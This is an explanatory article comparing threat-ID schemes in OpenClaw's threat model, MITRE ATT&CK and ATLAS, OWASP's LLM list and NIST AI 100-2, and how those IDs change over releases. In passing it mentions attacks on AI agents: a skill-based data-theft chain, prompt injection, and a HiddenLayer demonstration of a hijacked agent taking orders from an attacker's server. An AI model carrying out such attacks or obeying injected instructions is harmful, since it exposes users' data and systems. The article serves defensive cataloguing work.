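Engineers write threat IDs by hand in bug reports, code comments and messages. Cimino argued that modern computer interfaces gave people little reason to see the codes, which may be true of a doctor who picks a diagnosis from a menu, but it isn't true of these engineers. OpenClaw's chain for data theft through a skill is T-PERSIST-001 → T-EVADE-001 → T-EXFIL-003, which anyone who knows the tactics can roughly follow without looking anything up. In the ATLAS labels that OpenClaw maps these threats to, the same chain would be AML.T0010.001 → AML.T0043 → AML.T0009.

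A readable ID can also make some mistakes easier to notice. Swapping the last two digits of AML.T0051 gives AML.T0015, which is a real technique (Evade AI Model), so the error could easily go unnoticed. Someone who writes T-EVADE-004 instead of T-EXEC-004 has named a threat that does not exist. The protection is partial, since T-EXEC-003 is also a real threat and differs from T-EXEC-004 by one digit. McMurry and colleagues acknowledge that including the type of thing in an identifier's web address can similarly help people find errors in their data.

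People seem to prefer readable labels on things they handle. *Use of globally unique identifiers (GUIDs) to link herbarium specimen records* reports that herbaria widely attach catalogue numbers and similar identifiers to their plant specimens. It reports no known herbarium that uses labels with opaque, computer-generated identifiers. MITRE also uses readable codes in D3FEND, its catalogue of defences, such as D3-OTP for one-time passwords. *MITRE Mitigation*, documentation from the security data company Query, gives that code alongside ATT&CK's opaque T1003 and M1027.

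One solution is to use an opaque ID and always write the name beside it, as in "AML.T0051 (LLM Prompt Injection)". *Publishing FAIR Data*, which describes a database of disease-causing organisms and their hosts, takes this approach. It argues that with an opaque ID, the understanding of a concept can change without anyone wanting to rename it, while the name keeps it readable. For biological specimens, *Community Next Steps for Making Globally Unique Identifiers Work for Biocollections Data* suggests that the specimen's label could carry both a globally unique code and a "human-friendly identifier".

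The drawback is that people drop the name when they are in a hurry or short of space. OpenClaw's risk matrix has only IDs in its first column, so with opaque IDs that column would be a list of numbers. The maintainers could add a column of names, but would then have to keep the names consistent everywhere.

The risk of putting a readable category in a threat ID depends on who cites the ID. Many companies and products use ATT&CK's IDs, and MITRE cannot know everywhere they appear, so a readable category would be a liability there. OpenClaw has only 22 threats, and most references to them are probably in its own documents, so readable IDs are a reasonable choice. Replacing them now would make little sense, because OpenClaw would have to change all 22 IDs to avoid changing an occasional one later, and McMurry and colleagues warn that changing existing identifiers can do more harm than good.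 It would take less work to keep each ID permanently, record the current tactic in a separate field, and explain that the category in the ID is only the one the maintainers first chose.

### How the main schemes compare

| Scheme | Example | What the parts mean | What would make the ID out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | T-EXEC-004 | Threat, Execution, number 4 in that group | A change of tactic |
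| ATT&CK | T1110.001 | Technique 1110, sub-technique 1 | A change of parent technique |
| ATLAS | AML.T0051.001 | ATLAS, technique 51, second sub-technique | A change of parent technique |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | LLM06:2025 | Sixth place in the 2025 list | A new edition |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015 | NIST's list, class 01, item 5 | A change of class |

ATT&CK uses letters for the type of entry and numbers for the entry itself. MITRE's *ATT&CK IDs* lists T for techniques, TA for tactics, M for mitigations, G for hacking groups and S for software, among others. Tactics had no such IDs until October 2018. The type of entry meets McMurry and colleagues' conditions for including meaning in an identifier, but T and TA are similar enough that people sometimes confuse a technique with a tactic.

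The technique's number does not depend on its tactic. Strom and colleagues allow one technique to have several tactics, so a single tactic code could not represent them all.

**ATLAS** follows the same pattern but adds the prefix AML and renumbers the tactics that came from ATT&CK. MITRE probably introduced the new numbers around January 2022, when it created most of the current records. In the July 2026 data, MITRE stores the ATT&CK counterpart in a separate field, so AML.TA0005 (Execution) links to ATT&CK's TA0002.

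Giving ATLAS tactics their own IDs is consistent with McMurry and colleagues' advice to create new identifiers only for new knowledge and otherwise reuse existing ones, because MITRE had adapted definitions, such as that of Impact, for AI systems. If a tactic had the same ID in ATLAS and ATT&CK, readers could wrongly assume that the definitions were identical. Separate IDs also meant that ATLAS was unaffected when MITRE changed the meaning of TA0005 in ATT&CK.

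OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The numbers are ranks, so they can change with each edition. A report that mentions only "LLM06" is ambiguous because LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in the 2023 list but Excessive Agency (giving a model more permissions or freedom than it needs) in the 2025 list.

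McMurry and colleagues say an identifier must never move to a different thing, so reusing a number for a different risk is a serious fault by their standards. This is hard to avoid in a ranking, because readers expect the number to show how important a risk is. Adding the year, as in LLM06:2025, solves the problem as long as people include it. Many readers may not realise they need to, particularly because prompt injection was LLM01 in both editions.

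The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, the American standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, includes IDs. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and the first two digits match NISTAML.01, the class of attacks on availability. But an attacker can also use injected instructions to steal data, which isn't an attack on availability, and the ID has room for only one class. Medical codes have the same problem with hepatorenal syndrome, which involves both the liver and the kidneys.

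### How sub-technique numbers show the parent

ATT&CK and ATLAS technique identifiers don't show the tactic, but a sub-technique's identifier includes its parent's. Removing the last part of AML.T0051.001 gives its parent, AML.T0051, so a search for "AML.T0051" finds prompt injection and all its forms. This is the advantage that Cimino saw in hierarchical codes.

The scheme works only if each sub-technique has a single parent. Strom and colleagues made this a rule for ATT&CK because allowing more than one would have been complicated and hard to maintain, though they admit that a second parent would sometimes have made sense.

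A sub-technique therefore needs a new number if MITRE moves it to another parent, so ATT&CK has the same weakness as OpenClaw, but one level further down. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, MITRE created a technique called Social Engineering (T1684) in the April 2026 version and made Impersonation and Email Spoofing its sub-techniques. Their IDs now have to begin with T1684. Some other sub-techniques also received new IDs in that version.

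ATT&CK records a sub-technique's parent both in its ID and in a separate "subtechnique-of" link. MITRE could give sub-techniques ordinary technique numbers and change only the link when one moved to a new parent. But people reading an ID in a report would then have to look up the parent, so MITRE has in effect chosen convenience for readers over permanent IDs.

ATT&CK numbers sub-techniques from .001, while ATLAS starts at .000. AML.T0051.000 is therefore direct prompt injection, although someone used to ATT&CK might take it for prompt injection in general. McMurry and colleagues advise against using a dot in an identifier except to mark a version, so a biologist could also mistake AML.T0051.001 for version 1 of AML.T0051.

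### Who assigns the numbers, and why there are gaps

MITRE assigns the numbers in ATT&CK and ATLAS, and OpenClaw's maintainers assign those in their threat model. If contributors chose their own, two people could easily give different threats the same number. The contribution guide in OpenClaw's *docs* tells people to describe a threat in their own words and not to worry about the ID. A maintainer assigns the ID in the second of four review steps, when checking whether the attack is feasible and choosing its ATLAS mapping, so suggestions rejected in the first step don't use up numbers.

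A readable ID shows the threat's tactic, so the maintainers have to settle the tactic before they can assign the ID. They could assign an opaque number as soon as they received the threat, even if they were still arguing about which tactic it belonged under.

Numbers also go out of use, which leaves gaps. ATT&CK's numbers for corporate-network and mobile techniques start at T1001 and had reached at least T1684 by April 2026, so MITRE had used at least 684. According to MITRE, the April 2026 version had only 222 techniques for corporate networks and 77 for mobile devices, so fewer than half of the numbers still belonged to a current technique.

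When MITRE introduced sub-techniques in July 2020, it reduced the number of techniques for corporate networks from 266 to 156 and added 272 sub-techniques. It left the old numbers unused and did not renumber the remaining techniques. OpenClaw did the same when it removed recommendation R-001 and kept R-002 as the first in the list.

Leaving gaps in the numbering looks untidy, but it is safer than reusing retired numbers. If MITRE gave a retired number to a new technique, old detection rules with that number would appear to detect the new technique. Nothing would look broken, so the error could last for years. McMurry and colleagues give the example of a chemist who uses the wrong chemical because a database has reassigned its ID. If a number no longer matches any entry, it is obvious that something has changed.

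An unexplained gap in the numbering is still confusing. McMurry and colleagues recommend keeping a "tombstone page" for each retired identifier that gives the reason for its removal and names any replacement. OpenClaw's list of recommendations has no such note for R-001, so a new reader can't tell whether the maintainers finished the work, rejected it or made a numbering mistake.

### Prefixes and UUIDs

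A number that is unique in one catalogue may not be unique elsewhere. McMurry and colleagues found that "9606" identified a scientific article, a gene, a chemical and several entries in databases of species. A prefix solves this by creating a namespace, a set of identifiers in which each must be unique. In Query's *MITRE Technique*, for example, one data field can hold either T1595 from ATT&CK or AML.T0040 from ATLAS, and the prefix shows which catalogue the identifier comes from.

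OpenClaw's threat IDs have no project prefix. Another project that copied the scheme could have its own T-EXEC-004, and a company that used both products could not tell the two threats apart in a combined list. The short ID is fine inside OpenClaw's documentation, but outsiders should write "OpenClaw T-EXEC-004".

Prefixes depend on people choosing different ones. A universally unique identifier, or UUID, avoids this because it is so long that two people are extremely unlikely to produce the same one by chance. It consists of 32 hexadecimal digits, which can be the numbers 0 to 9 or the letters a to f. ATT&CK stores its data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, and MITRE's *STIX Foundation* explains that each entry has an ID made up of its type and a UUID. One example is:

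`attack-pattern--0042a9f5-f053-4769-b3ef-9ad018dfa298`

MITRE's *ATT&CK Specification Overview* describes this as the primary identifier, which programs are supposed to use, and the T number as a "human-readable" alias for people.

MITRE does not guarantee that ATT&CK IDs are unique. Before July 2019, according to MITRE's *Mitigation Schema*, each mitigation had the same ID as the technique it countered. Data from MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, still uses T1060 for a mitigation for Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder, a way of making a program start automatically on Windows. A search of old data for T1060 could therefore return both the attack and the defence. A program can tell them apart by their STIX IDs, which are different.

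ATLAS's 2026 data format also gives every entry a UUID, but of a different kind. The third group of digits in a UUID begins with its version number. This is 4 in the ATT&CK example above, which means the UUID was generated at random, and 5 in ATLAS's UUIDs, which means they were calculated from a namespace and a name. The same two inputs always give the same result, so two copies of a database can produce matching UUIDs without exchanging them. However, recalculating a UUID after the name changes would give a different result, so the maintainers have to store the original.

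Programs still need readable IDs to join some data sets, even when the entries also have UUIDs. MISP assigns its own UUIDs to the ATLAS entries in its collection and stores ATLAS IDs such as AML.T0008.002 beside them, so a program can match MISP's entries to MITRE's by ATLAS ID but not by UUID. VirusTotal and Query also identify techniques by the public IDs. Because other tools rely on these IDs, MITRE has to keep them almost as stable as the primary identifiers, even though they are supposed to be only aliases.

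UUIDs would add little for a project the size of OpenClaw, because the maintainers assign every ID themselves and can check a list of 22 threats for duplicates by eye. UUIDs would be more useful if several projects merged their threat models automatically, since each could add threats without asking the others which numbers were free.

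## What happens to an identifier when the taxonomy changes?

In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion in two and gave one of the new tactics the old ID, TA0005. Older searches for TA0005 still run, but they now match a narrower range of new attacks.

### Nine kinds of change

MITRE defines eight types of change in its release notes: new entries, major, minor and other version changes, patches, revocations, deprecations and deletions. Mergers and splits have no type of their own, so they appear in the notes as combinations of these. For someone who has written an ID in a detection rule or a report, nine kinds of change matter:

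| Change | What happens to the ID | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The entry gets a new ID | Query Public AI Services (T1682), new in v19 |
| Renaming | It stays the same | ML Model Access, now AI Model Access (AML.TA0000) |
| Change of scope | It stays the same, but the entry's version number rises | T1211, which now covers fewer kinds of exploit |
| Merger | Several old IDs lead to one new ID | T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006, now T1685 |
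| Split | One part may keep the ID, and the rest need new ones | TA0005, now TA0005 and TA0112 |
| Revocation | The old ID leads to a replacement | Email Spoofing, now T1684.002 |
| Deprecation | The ID goes out of use without a replacement | A mobile technique that disappeared after v11 |
| Reinstatement | The old entry comes back into use | The same mobile technique, in v20 |
| Deletion | The ID no longer leads to any record | OpenClaw's recommendation R-001 |

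Revocation, deprecation and deletion all take an entry out of use, but they leave a reader with different amounts of information. If an old incident report cites a revoked technique, the reader can follow a link to its replacement. A deprecated technique has no replacement, but its record is still in the data, so the reader can look up what the ID meant. A deleted technique no longer has a record to look up.

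A new name can also hide a change of scope. An older copy of MITRE's entry for T1211, *Exploitation for Defense Evasion*, included flaws in security software that attackers could use to disable or bypass that software. T1211 is now called Exploitation for Stealth, and a new technique, Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687), covers exploits that damage defences.

Someone with an old rule for T1211 therefore has to work out which of the two techniques the rule detects. The new descriptions do not always make this clear. MITRE still mentions "suppressing logging" under T1211, although suppressing a log arguably damages a defence.

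### Version numbers for entries and releases

MITRE treats a change in an ATT&CK entry's version number from 1.0 to 1.1 as minor and one from 1.0 to 2.0 as major. It lists any other jump, such as 1.0 to 1.2, under "other version changes". If MITRE only corrects a typo, a web address or some metadata, it calls the change a patch and keeps the same version number.

The catalogue as a whole has its own release numbers, which are easy to confuse with the version numbers of individual entries. MITRE released v19 on 28 April 2026, followed by two smaller updates, v19.1 and v19.2, and then v20 on 13 October. MITRE's *Hide Artifacts* (2020) lists the sub-technique for hidden files, T1564.001, at version 2.0. That number means that MITRE has made a major change to the entry, and does not refer to the second release of ATT&CK.

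A major version change is a reason to check an entry, but the technique itself may not have changed. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, compares v18 with v19 field by field. The entry on rootkits, programs that hide malicious software, went from version 1.3 to 2.0, but its description stayed the same. The main difference was that its tactic label changed from "defense-evasion" to "stealth".

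Many other entries got a new major version number for the same reason. A team that reviews every major change would have had a lot to read after v19, much of it unchanged. For this release, the changelog was more useful than the version numbers because it showed which field had changed.

### Why MITRE split Defense Evasion

Cat Self, who leads MITRE's work on macOS and Linux, explained the plan at ATT&CKcon 6.0, a conference about the catalogue, before MITRE published its rationale in a blog post in March 2026. *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, by the security software vendor D3 Security, reports two main reasons from her talk.

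Defense Evasion had more than 45 techniques and had become a "dumping ground" for many kinds of behaviour. It also did not fit ATT&CK's definition of a tactic, because attackers try to evade defences throughout an attack, not just at one point.

The argument from size is more convincing. Attackers try to stay hidden throughout an attack, so the second argument would count against Stealth as much as it did against Defense Evasion.

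A better reason for the split is that the two halves call for different responses. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that when an attacker is hiding, the defenders' tools still work, and analysts must look for malicious activity among normal events. When an attacker has broken a tool, analysts should contain the attack at once and check whether they can still trust the tool. Strom and colleagues already count differences in detection and defence as grounds for listing techniques separately, and the same reasoning applies to this split.

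The new definitions draw the line at whether the defences are still intact:

| Tactic | ID | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (until April 2026) | TA0005 | The attacker is trying to avoid detection | Either of the examples below |
| Stealth | TA0005 | The attacker conceals their actions and leaves the defences working | Giving malware the name of a normal program |
| Defense Impairment | TA0112 | The attacker breaks or weakens the defences | Turning off the antivirus software |

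The old definition comes from *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page where CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, reproduces ATT&CK's tactics. The wording for Defense Impairment follows MITRE, which now lists 18 techniques under that tactic.

Deciding which techniques belonged on which side was harder than the definitions suggest. Several of them ended up somewhere other than where Self had proposed in 2025:

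| Technique | Proposal in 2025 | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Modify Registry (T1112) | Delete it | Defense Impairment |
| BITS Jobs (T1197), misuse of a Windows file-transfer service | Remove the evasion label and leave it under Persistence | Stealth |
| Debugger Evasion (T1622) | The tactic for impairing defences | Stealth |
| Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure (T1578) | Mostly Stealth | Defense Impairment |
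| Indicator Removal (T1070) | Mostly the tactic for impairing defences | Stealth, except for clearing system logs |

The proposal was to delete Modify Registry because attackers almost always change the Windows registry, a database of settings, to achieve some other goal. MITRE reached that conclusion after examining all 269 recorded examples, yet the technique is still there. Self had presented the plan as open for discussion, so some of these differences may come from feedback. A team that relabelled its rules based on the 2025 proposal would have had to relabel some of them again in April.

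### From T1562 to T1685

The biggest changes to technique IDs were in Impair Defenses (T1562), which had 12 sub-techniques. MITRE revoked all 13 entries. It merged the parent and two of the sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and gave each of the other ten a new ID:

| What the old entry covered | New ID |
|---|---|
| Impairing defences in general (T1562) | T1685 |
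| Disabling security tools (T1562.001) | T1685 |
| Blocking the signals that security tools collect (T1562.006) | T1685 |
| Disabling Windows event logs (T1562.002) | T1685.001 |
| Disabling cloud logs | T1685.002 |
| Faking a healthy status display | T1685.003 |
| Disabling the Linux audit system | T1685.004 |
| Changing a system firewall (T1562.004) | T1686 |
| Changing a cloud firewall | T1686.001 |
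| Changing a firewall on a network device | T1686.002 |
| Restarting Windows in safe mode to avoid security software | T1688 |
| Forcing a system to use an older, weaker version of a feature | T1689 |
| Stopping a computer from recording typed commands | T1690 |

Two sub-techniques of Indicator Removal, which cover clearing logs on Windows and on Linux or Mac computers, also moved to T1685. Indicator Removal's list of sub-techniques now begins at T1070.003.

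MITRE moved the sub-technique for clearing Windows logs without changing a word of its description, but had to change its ID to T1685.005 because a sub-technique's ID contains its parent's. In the same release, MITRE kept the ID of a tactic whose meaning had changed.

Programs that read retired records can misclassify attacks. In the changelog, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense shows that MITRE changed the tactic label on the old Impair Defenses record (T1562) from "defense-evasion" to "stealth" and marked the record revoked. MITRE probably relabelled every record with the old tactic name at once. A program that reads T1562's tactic without checking whether the record is still in use would classify turning off antivirus software as Stealth, although the replacement, T1685, is under Defense Impairment.

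To help users find the new IDs, MITRE published a crosswalk, a table that lists each old identifier and what became of it. According to D3 Security, it comes as a JSON file for programs and as a spreadsheet-style CSV file. Users can filter the CSV by type of change, such as "Merged into new technique" or "Became new sub-technique".

A program can apply a crosswalk automatically when each old ID has exactly one replacement, as every revoked technique in the changelog does. For example, it can change every T1562.001 to T1685. It cannot reverse the change, because an entry marked T1685 could originally have been T1562, T1562.001 or T1562.006. A company that doesn't keep the original labels loses the detail it would need to compare new alerts with old ones by sub-technique.

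When a technique is split, the program has trouble even converting old identifiers to new ones. An old T1211 rule could now belong under T1211 or T1687, and only someone who knows what the rule detects can choose.

The changelog gives T1686 as the replacement for the firewall sub-technique T1562.004, but v19 also has a new sub-technique for Windows firewalls, T1686.003. For a rule about Windows, an automatic replacement with T1686 would be correct but less precise than T1686.003.

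### What a search for TA0005 now returns

The split affects searches of old alerts because security products store labels with each alert. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security product, explains that each alert keeps a copy of the ATT&CK labels its rule had when the alert was created. Changing the rule later affects only new alerts.

Three groups of behaviour used to have the label TA0005:

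- H, hiding from the defences, which is now Stealth (TA0005);
- B, breaking the defences, which is now Defense Impairment (TA0112);
- M, a smaller group that MITRE moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

Each group contains alerts from before and after the company changed its rules. If ∪ means "together with", a search over the whole period returns:

- for TA0005: H(old) ∪ B(old) ∪ M(old) ∪ H(new);
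- for TA0005 or TA0112: H(old) ∪ B(old) ∪ M(old) ∪ H(new) ∪ B(new).

Searching for TA0005 alone therefore returns every old evasion alert but misses the new alerts about broken defences. Elastic advises people who want both to search for TA0005 and TA0112 together. This recovers B(new) but not M(new), whose alerts now have another tactic's ID.

Suppose a company receives 100 evasion alerts a month, made up of 60 about hiding, 30 about broken defences and 10 in the group that moved elsewhere. Attackers keep doing exactly the same things, and the company changes all its rules on one day:

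| Search | Alerts in the month before | Alerts in the month after |
|---|---|---|
| TA0005 | 100 | 60 |
| TA0112 | 0 | 30 |
| TA0005 or TA0112 | 100 | 90 |

A manager who searched only for TA0005 would see evasion fall by 40%, while a search for TA0112 alone would seem to show a new kind of attack. Searching for both is the most accurate of the three, although it still shows a 10% fall.

Adding the two monthly totals can overcount alerts because, according to D3 Security, some techniques now belong to both tactics. An alert with both labels would count twice in the sum but only once in the combined search.

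The company cannot simply divide its records at 28 April either, because the meaning of TA0005 in an alert depends on when someone changed the rule that produced it. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to update the ones they wrote. If a company updated its antivirus rule in May and its firewall rule in July, two alerts from the same day in June could follow different versions of ATT&CK.

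Elastic's alerts store the tactic's name as well as its ID, so the old and new meanings of TA0005 can be told apart. The ID has its old meaning when the name is "Defense Evasion" and its new one when the name is "Stealth". Contrary to the usual advice about identifiers, the name is more exact than the ID here. Storing the ATT&CK release number with each alert would be better still, because it would also work for entries whose scope changes while their name stays the same.

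Old alerts about hiding and old alerts about broken defences were both labelled Defense Evasion, so an analyst who needs to separate them can look at the technique instead. For example, Subvert Trust Controls kept its ID, T1553, after the split, and MITRE now lists it under Defense Impairment. Most technique IDs did not change, so this method should work for most alerts, and the crosswalk covers the rest. It fails for rules that have only a tactic label, and it gives no clear answer for techniques such as T1211 that MITRE divided between the two tactics.

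### Was it right to keep TA0005?

Keeping the ID TA0005 helped with live monitoring. Many companies trigger automatic responses when an alert has a particular tactic label. If MITRE had retired TA0005, responses that depended on it would have stopped working for every kind of evasion as soon as a company changed its detection rules. Instead, those responses still work for attackers who hide, and the company only has to add TA0112.

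Stealth can also be seen as the same tactic with a narrower scope. The old definition was about avoiding detection, which still describes Stealth fairly well. ATT&CK entries normally keep their IDs when their scope changes, so on this view MITRE followed its usual practice by keeping the ID.

But an attacker who switches off a company's antivirus software is also trying to avoid detection, and the old TA0005 plainly covered that. Anyone who now looks up the ID from a 2024 report will find a definition that excludes part of what the report's writer may have meant. Cimino warned against a similar relabelling of old hepatitis diagnoses. Elastic describes Stealth as reusing a retired ID, which McMurry and colleagues advise maintainers never to do.

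The error is also hard to notice because, after a company updates its rules, a search for TA0005 still finds plenty of alerts, and nothing in the results suggests that a whole category is missing. A search for T1562, by contrast, finds no new alerts, so someone will probably ask why.

Other datasets can pick up an ID's new meaning without anyone checking whether it fits. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, now lists TA0005 as *Stealth*, but ATLAS still links its own Defense Evasion tactic to that ID.

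Two new IDs would probably have been the better choice. Companies had to review their rules anyway because of TA0112 and the changes to T1562, and an obvious break damages long-term records less than a partial one. MITRE could have reduced the disruption to automatic responses by announcing the new IDs one release in advance. But the better choice depends on how people use the labels. A company that bases its responses to alerts on the tactic and seldom looks at data more than a month old is better off with what MITRE did.

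The split also went against ATT&CK's design paper, in which Strom and colleagues expected tactics to stay relatively static because attackers' goals are unlikely to change. This has mostly held up. ATT&CK has gained only one tactic for corporate networks since 2021, while MITRE has added and retired techniques throughout.

MITRE split the tactic in April 2026 because its list of techniques had grown too long and too mixed to be useful. Attackers' goals had not changed. As D3 Security points out, the threats were the same on the day of the release as on the day before. Tactics describe goals, but they also divide a catalogue into sections people can use, so they may have to change even when the goals stay the same.

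### Other changes in ATT&CK, ATLAS and OpenClaw

The move to sub-techniques in July 2020 changed far more IDs than the 2026 split did. At least 110 technique numbers went out of use at once, though many of the behaviours they identified remained as sub-techniques with new numbers.

MITRE has renumbered some techniques twice. Disabling Security Tools was T1089 until 2020, when it became T1562.001, and since April 2026 it has been T1685. Someone updating a detection rule from 2019 would have to follow both replacements in order, which is possible only because MITRE keeps revoked entries on record.

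ATT&CK's catalogue for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power grids and water plants, went through a smaller version of the same change in v19. MITRE revoked nine techniques and replaced them with sub-techniques. Default Credentials, for example, became a sub-technique of the new Insecure Credentials technique. It kept its name, so a search by name would still find it, but a search by its old ID would lead only to the revoked entry.

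In **ATLAS**, by contrast, MITRE replaced "ML", for machine learning, with "AI" in the names of many entries but kept their IDs. ML Model Access became AI Model Access but is still AML.TA0000. A detection rule or project threat model that used the ID needed no change. A search of old reports for "AI Model Access" will miss those that use the earlier name, which is a good reason to search by ID.

The change may affect more than wording, because AI is a broader term than machine learning. Read literally, the new names could cover systems that do not learn from data. This matters little while the catalogue's recent cases are mostly about language models and agents, all of which use machine learning. If MITRE started adding attacks on other kinds of AI under the same IDs, the renaming would become a change of scope.

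**Reinstatements** show why a deprecated entry and its number are worth keeping. In v20, MITRE restored a mobile technique called Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in v11. A year earlier, v18 had restored another mobile technique for abusing a phone's accessibility features, which MITRE had deprecated in v7, according to Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates*. If MITRE had reassigned either number, it could not have restored the technique under its old ID.

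A reinstated technique is easy to overlook because MITRE's release notes don't list it as new. MITRE defines a new entry as one that exists only in the latest release, and a deprecated entry stays in the data. The v20 notes therefore have no section for new mobile techniques, even though a reinstated technique raised the number of mobile techniques from 77 in v19 to 78.

ATLAS appears to have handled some returning tactics differently. When Lateral Movement came back in 2025, its record had a new creation date, so a program that reads only the current file would treat it as a new tactic.

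OpenClaw's maintainers have been more careful with links than with numbers, and have kept old links to headings working. Those links are identifiers too, since people save them and paste them into bug reports. Keeping them working serves the same purpose as pointing a revoked entry to its replacement.

The maintainers removed recommendation R-001 without explanation, which is a deletion in ATT&CK's terms. Adding one line to the list, such as "R-001: completed, VirusTotal now scans skills", would make it a deprecation.

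## Who maintains these taxonomies, and how does a new threat get in?

MITRE's staff decide what goes into ATT&CK and ATLAS, and OpenClaw's maintainers decide what goes into their threat model. Outsiders can suggest entries for all three, but the standard of evidence and the pace differ a lot. For example, HiddenLayer's attack ends with a compromised OpenClaw agent fetching orders from the attacker's server. None of the 22 threats in OpenClaw's model describes this, so a researcher who had seen the demonstration might reasonably propose it as a new entry, but the proposal would fare differently in each catalogue.

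### ATT&CK: real attacks only

Most of ATT&CK comes from public reports of intrusions, but outsiders can also propose a technique. According to MITRE's *Contribute*, they should describe the behaviour, show where real attackers used it, name the closest existing technique and explain how theirs differs.

The HiddenLayer proposal would fail because the only evidence is a demonstration by researchers. MITRE does not accept hypothetical techniques, lab proofs of concept, or behaviour seen only in red-team exercises. If a criminal group later copied the attack, the researcher could try again with a public report of the incident. Even then, MITRE might not create a new entry, because ATT&CK already covers controlling a compromised computer through web traffic, and MITRE uses many contributions to strengthen existing entries.

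MITRE receives too many proposals to answer each one, and it advises people to get in touch before doing much work on a draft. It credits those whose material it uses, including 12 people for the October 2026 release. The full list of contributors has hundreds of names, mostly from security companies and banks.

The ban on laboratory techniques seems stricter than MITRE's earlier practice. MITRE's FAQ still mentions using public research on new techniques, because attackers often adopt them quickly, and Strom and colleagues also allowed this. But the FAQ looks old, since it describes ATT&CK as having two parts, for corporate networks and mobile devices, while MITRE's releases now also cover industrial control systems. The stricter rule probably applies to contributors today.

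An accepted technique then has to wait for a release. MITRE's *Version History* shows that since October 2020, major releases have come only in April and October. Smaller releases between those dates fix mistakes but don't usually add content. A technique that just missed v19 on 28 April 2026 had to wait 168 days for v20.

### ATLAS: demonstrations count

The researcher would do better with ATLAS, where a demonstration is enough. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that contributors have new ways to submit techniques, mitigations and case studies. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the website automatically checks an uploaded case study against a schema, a formal description of the fields a file must contain. This catches a missing field but not a false claim, so someone still has to judge whether the attack works and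 is new.

Since September 2025, MITRE's data file has also given each technique a maturity label. MITRE defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** someone has shown in a research or academic setting that the technique works.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

HiddenLayer's attack would count as "demonstrated". If an attacker later used the same method, MITRE could change the label to "realized" and keep the ID.

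MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly, publishing 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, with a seven-month gap in 2024. It has since moved to monthly releases, so an accepted technique should now appear within weeks, compared with up to half a year for ATT&CK.

### OpenClaw: an issue and a review

For OpenClaw's own threat model, the researcher would open an issue, a public post in the project's tracker, and describe the attack in plain words. The affected components, a guess at the severity and links to related research are helpful but optional. The maintainers promise to look at new submissions within 48 hours. They then check that the attack is feasible, assign the threat ID, the ATLAS mapping and the risk level, tidy up the entry and merge it. Anyone can suggest a mitigation by opening an issue or a pull request, which is a proposed edit to the files. Small corrections can go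 straight to a pull request.

The maintainers would probably accept that HiddenLayer's attack is feasible, but they would have trouble assigning it an ID because none of their tactic codes covers command and control. They would have to put the threat under the nearest group, probably Persistence or Execution, or create a ninth code. ATLAS already has a command and control tactic, so a contributor there would not have this problem.

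The 48-hour promise covers only the first look at a proposal. The eight threats that thebenignhacker proposed were still waiting in April 2026. The first six groups in the documentation contain the same 16 threat IDs that OpenClaw listed on 4 February, so an open process with a low bar has added nothing to those groups in almost ten months. Some new threats may have gone to the longer list on the project's trust website, where the guide directs proposals.

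The three standards of evidence compare as follows:

| Evidence for the attack | ATT&CK | ATLAS | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has described it, but nobody has tried it | No | No label covers this | Yes, if the maintainers find it feasible |
| It works in a research setting | No | Yes, as "feasible" | Yes |
| It works on a realistic system | No | Yes, as "demonstrated" | Yes |
| Attackers have used it in a real incident | Yes | Yes, as "realized" | Yes |

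OpenClaw's answers assume that the attack applies to OpenClaw.

### What waiting for evidence costs

MITRE added prompt injection to ATT&CK at least 13 months after adding it to ATLAS. ATLAS already had an entry for it by September 2025, when MITRE added triggered injection as a further sub-technique. ATT&CK added it with v20 in October 2026, as one of nine additions for corporate networks (Rees, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*). The release also covers data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese security news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). Before v20, a team that used only ATT&CK had no ID for one of the best-known attacks on language models.

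MITRE has good reasons to add techniques to ATT&CK slowly. Many companies measure their defences against its list, so a new technique creates work for all of them. They may write detection rules, buy products and test their staff. If attackers never use the technique, that effort is wasted, and some of it probably took time away from defending against attacks that do happen.

The case against waiting is that a lack of public incidents is weak evidence that an attack is harmless. Victims rarely publish attacks on them, as Strom and colleagues acknowledge. They may also not notice an attack that uses only the agent's permitted tools. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection is again first in OWASP's latest list of risks, so OWASP's experts evidently don't treat the number of incidents as decisive.

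A newcomer could also take a gap in ATT&CK as a sign that a danger does not exist. This is a bigger problem for AI systems than for Windows networks, because developers keep giving agents new tools and new kinds of memory. If a technique can be added only after a public incident, the catalogue will lag behind the agents in use.

ATLAS's maturity labels are a sensible answer to this, since they let MITRE add a technique early while showing how little evidence supports it. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter on the ATLAS website that lets users select techniques by maturity. A team that prefers ATT&CK's standard can view only "realized" techniques, while a team designing a new agent can include the rest.

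The labels need careful reading, however. They record the strongest evidence for a technique and not how often attackers use it, so a single incident is enough for "realized". They also depend on the level of detail. In the July 2026 data, MITRE gives these labels to the first entries in the catalogue:

| Entry | Maturity |
|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) | Demonstrated |
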